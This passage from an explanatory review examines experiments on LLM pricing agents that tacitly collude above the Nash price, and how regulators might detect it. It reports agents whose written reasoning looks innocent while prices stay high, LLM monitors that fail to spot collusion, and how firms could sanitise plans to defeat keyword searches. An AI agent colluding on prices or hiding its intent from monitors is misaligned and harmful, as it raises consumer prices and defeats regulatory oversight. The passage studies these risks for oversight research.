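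In one intervention, the agents' instructions included a warning that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that "sustained supra-competitive pricing patterns may trigger intervention or penalties". The warning had no effect on the agents' actual profits.

The other intervention left the instructions alone and reduced the profit the agent saw by

penalty = detection probability × accumulated overcharge

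The detection probability rises when average prices over the last 25 periods are well above the Nash price, or when prices increase. The accumulated overcharge grows with each unit the firm sells above the Nash price and gradually fades. If both firms charged 1.73 for a long time, each would lose about 5.2 of its profit of 31.2 per period. At the monopoly price, each would lose about 16.3 of 33.7, leaving it with less than the 22.3 it could earn at the Nash price.

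| Intervention | Average price, P1 | Index, P1 | P1 runs above the Nash price | Index, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | −0.166 |
| Written warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | −0.044 |
| Payoff penalty | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | −0.091 |

The warning removed more than half of the overpricing under P1, so text can help steer these agents. But most runs stayed above the Nash price, and the penalty brought prices lower without any text about regulation. Garra concludes that changing incentives works better than warnings alone.

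This is plausible, but the experiment compares one rather vague warning with one particular penalty. A blunter instruction, such as a maximum price, might have worked better than either. The average prices under the two interventions differ by only about 7 cents, and with so few runs that difference could partly be luck. Garra calls the results exploratory. Under P2, where prices were already below the Nash price, they were slightly higher with the warning than without it.

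Warnings may also affect other models differently. *Collusion Risks* tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that kept no saved plans. The model's average price was 1.67 by default. When the instructions mentioned monitoring, it was between 1.57 and 1.72, depending on the wording. An instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price to 1.90, while profits fell. The model seems to have become worse at pricing rather than more competitive. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions.

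#### What the agents wrote under each intervention

Garra also searched the plans for sentences about price wars. He found 503 in the runs with the warning and 670 in the runs with the penalty, and describes both as large reductions from the original 1,610. But the original figure seems to come from 42 runs and the others from 14 each. That is about 38 sentences per run without an intervention, 36 with the warning and 48 with the penalty. So agents with the penalty wrote about price wars at least as often as agents without an intervention, although P1 prices had fallen almost to the Nash level.

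An investigator who read only the plans could easily have suspected the wrong agents. With the warning, some plans mentioned complying with antitrust law, but six of the seven P1 runs stayed above the Nash price. With the penalty, P1 plans often recommended stable coordination at around $1.47, almost exactly the Nash price.

The plans also did little to explain the lower prices. Garra searched them for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that any agent had noticed the regulator. Most of the relevant matches were about losing sales to a cheaper competitor, and others were accidental, such as "refine". The agents had seen only lower profits, so they had little basis for naming the cause.

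### Reading plans or judging prices

*Collusion Risks* argues that regulators should judge agents by their behaviour because their reasoning is not reliable evidence of collusion. In the main experiment on this point, the researchers altered the small DeepSeek model's activations as it reasoned, to push it towards either competition or collusion. Agents pushed hardest towards competition charged an average of 1.49, close to the Nash price, while those pushed hardest towards collusion earned profits 78% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. Another copy of the model read the reasoning and estimated how likely the agent was to be colluding, but its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34%. A panel of seven models did no better at telling the two kinds of agent apart.

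This shows that reasoning can look equally innocent at very different prices, but only after researchers have interfered with the network. An ordinary agent's reasoning may be more informative. Even in this experiment, a separate measure, apparently of whether the reasoning favoured higher prices, rose as the researchers pushed the model towards collusion (correlation 0.77, p = 0.04). The text may therefore have contained some information about where prices were heading, though the judges could not recognise collusion in it. Explicit instructions to collude also clearly affected the reasoning, so reading it could expose a firm that gives them.

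Lee and Park likewise conclude that oversight should rest mainly on pricing outcomes. But prices are hard to judge in a real market. Researchers can calculate the Nash price in a simulation because they wrote the demand formula, but a regulator has no such formula. A price of 1.80 could result from tacit collusion, but also from high costs or loyal customers. A regulator also can't tell from prices whether a firm used a rival's confidential data, which matters a great deal in law.

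*Collusion Risks* proposes avoiding some of these problems by testing agents in simulated markets and certifying them before firms can use them. The tests would have to stay off the public internet and change often so that developers could not train models to pass them. The paper acknowledges the objections that simple simulations may not predict behaviour in real markets and that certification would hold machines to a stricter standard than people. It replies that real markets have features, such as stable competitors and predictable demand, that could make collusion even easier. Still, an agent could pass the tests and price differently after a year of real sales, so a regulator would also need to watch actual prices.

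Others want regulators to look at the instructions people give to agents. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, recommend that firms disclose these instructions and test different wordings before deployment. They had two Gemini agents choose how much to produce of two products. Agents given instructions about efficiency each specialised in a different product after two rounds, while agents told to dominate the market took five rounds to specialise partially. The experiment was small. Instructions are better evidence of intent than plans in one respect, because people at the firm usually write or approve them. However, a harmless-looking instruction can still lead to high prices, as P1 does.

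Publishing plans could make matters worse by giving competitors a way to communicate. A rival could read, for example, "hold at 1.90 unless the competitor cuts". Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises companies not to publicly disclose information about their pricing algorithms, partly because regulators could interpret the disclosure as communication with competitors. Firms could avoid this by giving their plans only to regulators.

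If regulators penalised certain phrases, firms would have a reason to make the plans look innocent. They could defeat a keyword search by instructing the agents never to mention price wars. Such a search would also miss any unwritten predisposition like the one Fish and colleagues attribute to P1 agents.

The best reason to keep plans is that investigators can use them in experiments. Glad points out that every query to a pricing model leaves a log, but investigators need more than the logged plans and prices to rerun a period. The firm must also keep the full instructions, insights and market history that the agent saw, and the developer must still offer the same version of the model. An investigator could then replace only the plan and check whether the agent still holds its price.
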